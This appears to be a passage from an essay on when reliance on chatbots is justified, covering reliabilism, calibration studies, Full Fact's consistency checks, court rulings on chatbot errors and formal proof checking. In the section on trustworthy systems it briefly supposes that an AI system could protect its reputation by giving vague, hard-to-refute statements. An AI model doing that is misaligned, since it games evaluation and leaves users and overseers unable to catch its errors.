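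Language models are essentially opaque to people by this definition. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce each word or piece of a word. For Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights, that is about 54 billion operations. A person doing one operation per second nonstop would need about 1,700 years to produce a single word, and the completed arithmetic still wouldn't explain why the word was "Ulaanbaatar". Interpretability researchers can recover only parts of such an explanation.

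Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that opacity need not prevent justified belief. Their position, computational reliabilism, applies the reliabilist view of justification to computer simulations. A user who can't follow a simulation's steps therefore needs evidence that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such evidence. The table applies them to a weather forecast, which suits their account well, and to a chatbot.

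| Evidence of reliability | Weather forecast | Chatbot answering general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Programmers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | There are no equations for a right answer, but developers can compare answers with known ones |
| Robustness | Small changes in the starting data should seldom change tomorrow's forecast much | Rewording a question should not change the answer, but sometimes does |
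| History of success and failure | Every day adds a forecast and an outcome | Many right answers, on a very uneven mix of subjects |
| Expert knowledge | Meteorologists built the model and can spot an absurd result | Experts can judge answers in their own fields |

Durán and Formanek were writing about simulations, most of which have one subject. A weather forecaster's record covers the same subject as the next forecast. A chatbot takes questions about anything, so its record in one field may be a poor guide to its reliability in another. Suppose someone has used a chatbot for a year to convert recipes and repair spreadsheets, with good results every time, and now asks how much notice a landlord must give. Those results are hardly evidence that the chatbot is reliable on tenancy law, still less on the law where they live.

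Measuring instruments are also reliable only within a certain range, but their makers usually state it. A kitchen thermometer may have a printed range of −20 to 50 degrees, so a cook who puts it in boiling sugar is at fault if the reading is wrong. Chatbots don't come with a list of the subjects on which they are reliable, and they answer questions about other subjects in the same style. Test results broken down by subject are a partial substitute, but a result for "law" may not show whether a chatbot is reliable about one clause in one lease.

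A user's own experience with a chatbot is also weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. Somebody who has asked 200 questions and noticed four wrong answers may conclude that the chatbot is right 98 percent of the time. But if they could check only 40 of the answers, the chatbot was right on 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The user doesn't know how many of the other 160 were right. Those were the questions on which the user most needed help, and the chatbot may have done worse on them than on questions the user could have answered anyway. And if the company replaces the model, part of the user's experience will be with a different model from the one now answering.

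These objections don't refute computational reliabilism, which doesn't imply that success in one field carries over to another. But they mean that it justifies much less reliance on a chatbot than on a weather forecast, and that reliance on a chatbot has to be justified separately in each field.

### Would accurate answers be enough?

Some philosophers and scientists think that relying on a chatbot would be a mistake even if it were accurate in every field. In 2025 Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues introduced the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces the evaluation of a claim. People feel that they have knowledge, but no one has done the work that would normally support it.

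*Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) summarizes and then criticizes the argument of Quattrociocchi's group, which divides human judgement into seven stages and pairs each with something a language model does. For example, the group pairs taking in a situation with splitting text into tokens, and weighing values with predicting probabilities. It finds a "fault line" at every stage, arguing that a model has no experience of the world, cannot hold on to a belief and does not monitor its own thinking. The group attributes these limits to how models are built, and so concludes that Epistemia "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned".

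This conclusion is right about a user who believes an answer because it reads like an expert's. That user would have believed a false answer in the same style, so if the answer is true, the user has been lucky, much as the model was lucky to name Ms Berg as prime minister after her return to office. High accuracy makes such luck common without giving this user a reason for the belief. But the conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every user. A person who relies on a chatbot because careful tests have shown it to be accurate on this kind of question does have a reason, the same sort people have for believing a railway timetable.

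Cabitza and Colombo share the worry about fluent text but think Quattrociocchi's group makes an unfair comparison. The group compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search tools, users and organizations that surround it in practice. Much of the difference therefore comes from how the group set up the comparison. People on their own also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence. They are often reliable only because written records, repeated experiments and hostile reviewers catch their errors.

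Cabitza and Colombo point out that astronomers and doctors depend on telescopes and databases, even though telescopes do not perceive and databases do not remember. They can do so because their professions have settled what may go into the device, how to control it, who may challenge the result and who is responsible for using it. Cabitza and Colombo also want people to ask what job someone has given a language model, who checks its output and who is responsible for its use.

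The reply refutes the claim that a machine without beliefs can never contribute to knowledge, but it doesn't help someone using a chatbot alone, with no reviewer or colleague. For that person, the bare comparison is less unfair. The two positions also lead to different remedies. If the fault lies in how models are built, a hospital can do little except wait for a different kind of machine, but if it lies in how people use the model, the hospital can have a pharmacist check every dose.

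Hila has another reason for thinking accuracy is not enough. Hila takes reflective knowledge to require good reasons and not just a reliable source. As chatbots become more reliable, people have less incentive to understand things for themselves. If enough people stop trying to, a society may lose the ability to produce and examine the reasons on which its reliable sources depend.

Taken strictly, this standard would rule out much of what people ordinarily know. Most people who know that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old could not date a rock. Hila allows for this by letting a person who can't evaluate a claim directly evaluate its source instead, as long as they do so consistently and meet a higher standard in their own profession. The worry is most convincing when applied to that last condition. If the accounts staff in the earlier example let an agent handle all invoices for ten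 years, nobody may be left who remembers why the team used to phone suppliers about new bank details. However, Hila is arguing about what might happen and offers no measurements of what has happened.

### Three properties of a trustworthy system

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, turn from users to the systems themselves. All eight authors work at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They are concerned with systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and, in doing so, change what other people read and believe, for example by running experiments, writing news or organizing archives. They ask three things of such a system, and want each to be something that people can verify:

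- epistemic competence
- robust falsifiability
- epistemically virtuous behaviour

They set aside the question of whether AI has justified beliefs, because a system can help or harm public knowledge either way. Their position is close to reliabilism, since they hold that a system need not understand truth as long as it tracks truth reliably. In Ryan's terms, they are setting conditions for reliance, though they call it trust.

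Competence is the easiest property to find evidence for, because tests of factual accuracy measure part of it. But competence alone would leave users unable to tell where it ends. Falsifiability helps because users need not take a claim on faith if someone can show it to be wrong. "The tribunal ruled for the tenant in 2019, and here is the decision" is much easier to refute, if false, than "Courts tend to favour tenants in such cases." A system could therefore protect its reputation by preferring vague statements like the second. Users would then have to rely on virtuous behaviour, such as admitting ignorance, for errors that neither they nor the tests catch.

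A system can also be better than another on one of the three properties and worse on a second. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is more competent than Gemini 4 Carbon at factual questions but worse at admitting ignorance. Marchal and colleagues also want technical systems for tracing where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to manage without AI. They warn that human experts may stop reviewing what AI systems produce, partly because there is so much of it. Nobody might then try to falsify a claim, even if it could be falsified in principle.

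### What users think a model knows

A model may have useful information about which of its answers are likely to be right, but this helps users only if it reaches them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of it does. They showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

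The study reports two gaps. The calibration gap concerns how well confidence matches accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, its internal confidence averages 62 percent, and users give its answers an 80 percent chance of being right. The users' error is 20 points and the model's only 2. The discrimination gap concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 75 percent of pairs, and the users' estimates do so in 55 percent, then users are close to guessing although the model has information that would help them. (These numbers are invented to show the definitions.)

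Participants who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, for instance by opening with an admission of doubt when confidence was low, both gaps narrowed.

The result about length is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will justify reliance. A longer explanation gives readers more to check, but participants became more confident without checking anything. The result about wording is more encouraging because it shows that people respond to expressions of doubt in a model's answers. The models in the study are old, but the main lesson is about readers and probably still holds: a developer can raise users' confidence by making answers longer, without making the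 model more accurate.

People also defer to machines for other reasons. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports on research by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit. The research noted that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The ODI also tested models on questions about British government services and found that every model's answers varied widely in quality. When it gave the models examples to follow, their answers became shorter and less accurate.

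### Different answers on different days

People would soon throw away a thermometer that read 15 degrees and then 25 in the same room. Chatbot users rarely ask the same question twice, so they seldom find out whether the answer would have changed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff reviewed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand and scored them for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

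Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. They also presented outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A similar mistake about prescriptions would mislead many people, because most adults pay for them in England and nobody does in Scotland. A Glasgow resident given the English rule would have no reason to doubt it unless they already knew that health policy differs between the four nations.

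Someone who doesn't know the right answers can still use a model's contradictions to work out a minimum error rate. If two replies to the same question contradict each other and the facts have not changed in between, at least one reply is wrong. So if a model contradicts itself in 10 percent of such pairs, at least 5 percent of its answers must be wrong. Asking again is an easy way to expose an unreliable answer, but getting the same answer is weak confirmation, because a model with outdated information may keep naming a prime minister who has left office.

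Full Fact's sample is small, with 22 questions, mostly about one country. It is still a better guide for British users than a general test score because it covers the kind of question they are likely to ask, a reason that computational reliabilism suggests.

### When the law calls reliance reasonable

Courts have begun to decide when a person may rely on a machine, usually in cases where someone has lost money. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow passengers to claim the reduction after travelling. Moffatt applied after his flight, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

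He brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small disputes. To succeed, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and carelessly made, that he had reasonably relied on it, and that he had lost money as a result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that he had shown all of this and awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

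Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal answered that he had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The company therefore bore the responsibility that Ryan finds missing in machines. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably not a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked.

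A German court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026, when somebody searched for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google had suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. The AI had mixed the publisher up with other businesses. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction prohibiting Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach.

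Search engines are normally liable for other people's pages only after someone has told them of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and with connections that none of the linked pages made. The first article it cited didn't mention the publisher. Google argued that sensible users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that being able to check a statement does not normally free its maker from liability, and that users ordinarily have no reason to check an overview that reads as complete. It added that the overviews would be far less useful if people had to open every link anyway.

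Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. That theory may not last, since Google told Xpert.Digital (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026) that it disagrees with the ruling and plans to appeal.

Both decisions are about who should bear the cost of a false statement, and a company can owe compensation even for an answer that a cautious person would have checked. But a company that has to pay when its chatbot is wrong has a reason to make it reliable, so customers are somewhat more justified in relying on it. The company then gives customers what Moran calls assurance, which the machine can't give.

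### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cannot use Moffatt's defence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case of its kind, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and submitted a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and whether the others were fake, and it answered that they were all real and could be found in standard legal databases. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He imposed a $5,000 fine.

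The lawyer did check the citations, but he did so by asking the model that had supplied them. Suppose 10 of 100 citations are false, and a check never rejects a true one. A search in a legal database might catch nine of the ten, leaving one false citation among the 91 that pass, or about 1 percent. If the model catches only two of its errors when asked again, eight remain among 98, or about 8 percent. Asking the model again therefore lowers the error rate only slightly from the original 10 percent, although it may leave the lawyer feeling just as safe as the database search would.

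Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Yet the number of new cases has been falling.

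| 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the fall may be temporary. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. Those 944 are over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many of the older cases late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too, though the drop in the fourth quarter looks too large for late additions to explain fully.

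The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Web search helps models find real sources much more than it helps them describe those sources correctly, and a judge can spot a nonexistent case more quickly than a real one that does not support the argument. For one British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin's database lists one invented decision and four misrepresented ones.

Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in the United Kingdom. Lee provisionally classifies 64 percent as involving people representing themselves and 18 percent as involving lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often, since nobody knows how many people in each use AI.

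It seems harsh to judge people who represent themselves in court as strictly as lawyers for relying on a citation that a machine made up. A lawyer knows to look up a citation, has a database to search, and can tell whether the decision supports the point. Someone contesting a dismissal alone may lack all of this and have no money for advice. Their reliance is more excusable but no better supported by evidence, and the court still has to deal with a case that does not exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that an authority is accurately cited takes far more background knowledge than checking that it exists.

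### Checking a proof instead of trusting its author

The reliability of a source matters much less when there is a good way to check its answer. A reader can check a solved sudoku by going through the rows, columns and boxes, no matter who solved it. However, most checks settle only part of the question.

| Answer | Check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A court decision | Look it up | Whether it supports the argument |
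| A claim with a source | Open the page | Whether the page is right |
| A computer program | Run it on test cases | How it behaves in other cases |
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement expresses what people meant |

The last of these comes closest to replacing trust. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from fixed rules. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step is valid. It applies the same check whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or a language model prone to hallucination. A reader still has to rely on the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to inspect, and because it does the same job every time, it has the kind of record that computational reliabilism requires.

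On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Accepting it did not require anyone to decide whether OpenAI's model knew any physics or was usually right.

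An outside committee was still useful because the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. A proof checker would accept a proof that "every prime number between 24 and 28 is divisible by 7", which is true because there are no primes between 24 and 28. A reader who saw only that the theorem had passed might think it revealed something about primes. Formal languages also have conventions that a newcomer might not expect. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning.

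For Yang–Mills theory, the formal statement has to define what it means for such a theory to exist. If the definition left out a requirement, something much simpler might satisfy it, such as a theory whose particles never affect one another. The proof would then be valid but would not answer the question physicists had asked. No proof checker can detect this, because the physicists' question is not part of its input. A person who knows the subject has to read the definitions and compare them with what the field means by the words. That is far less work than following the whole proof, but it takes background knowledge that specialists rarely write down in full. The reader should also check which assumptions the author has added to the standard ones, which the proof checker Lean can list.

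The committee's only complaint, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), was that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker treats borrowed and new steps alike, so the missing credit did not affect whether the proof passed. Recognizing whose ideas the proof used required people who knew the earlier papers.
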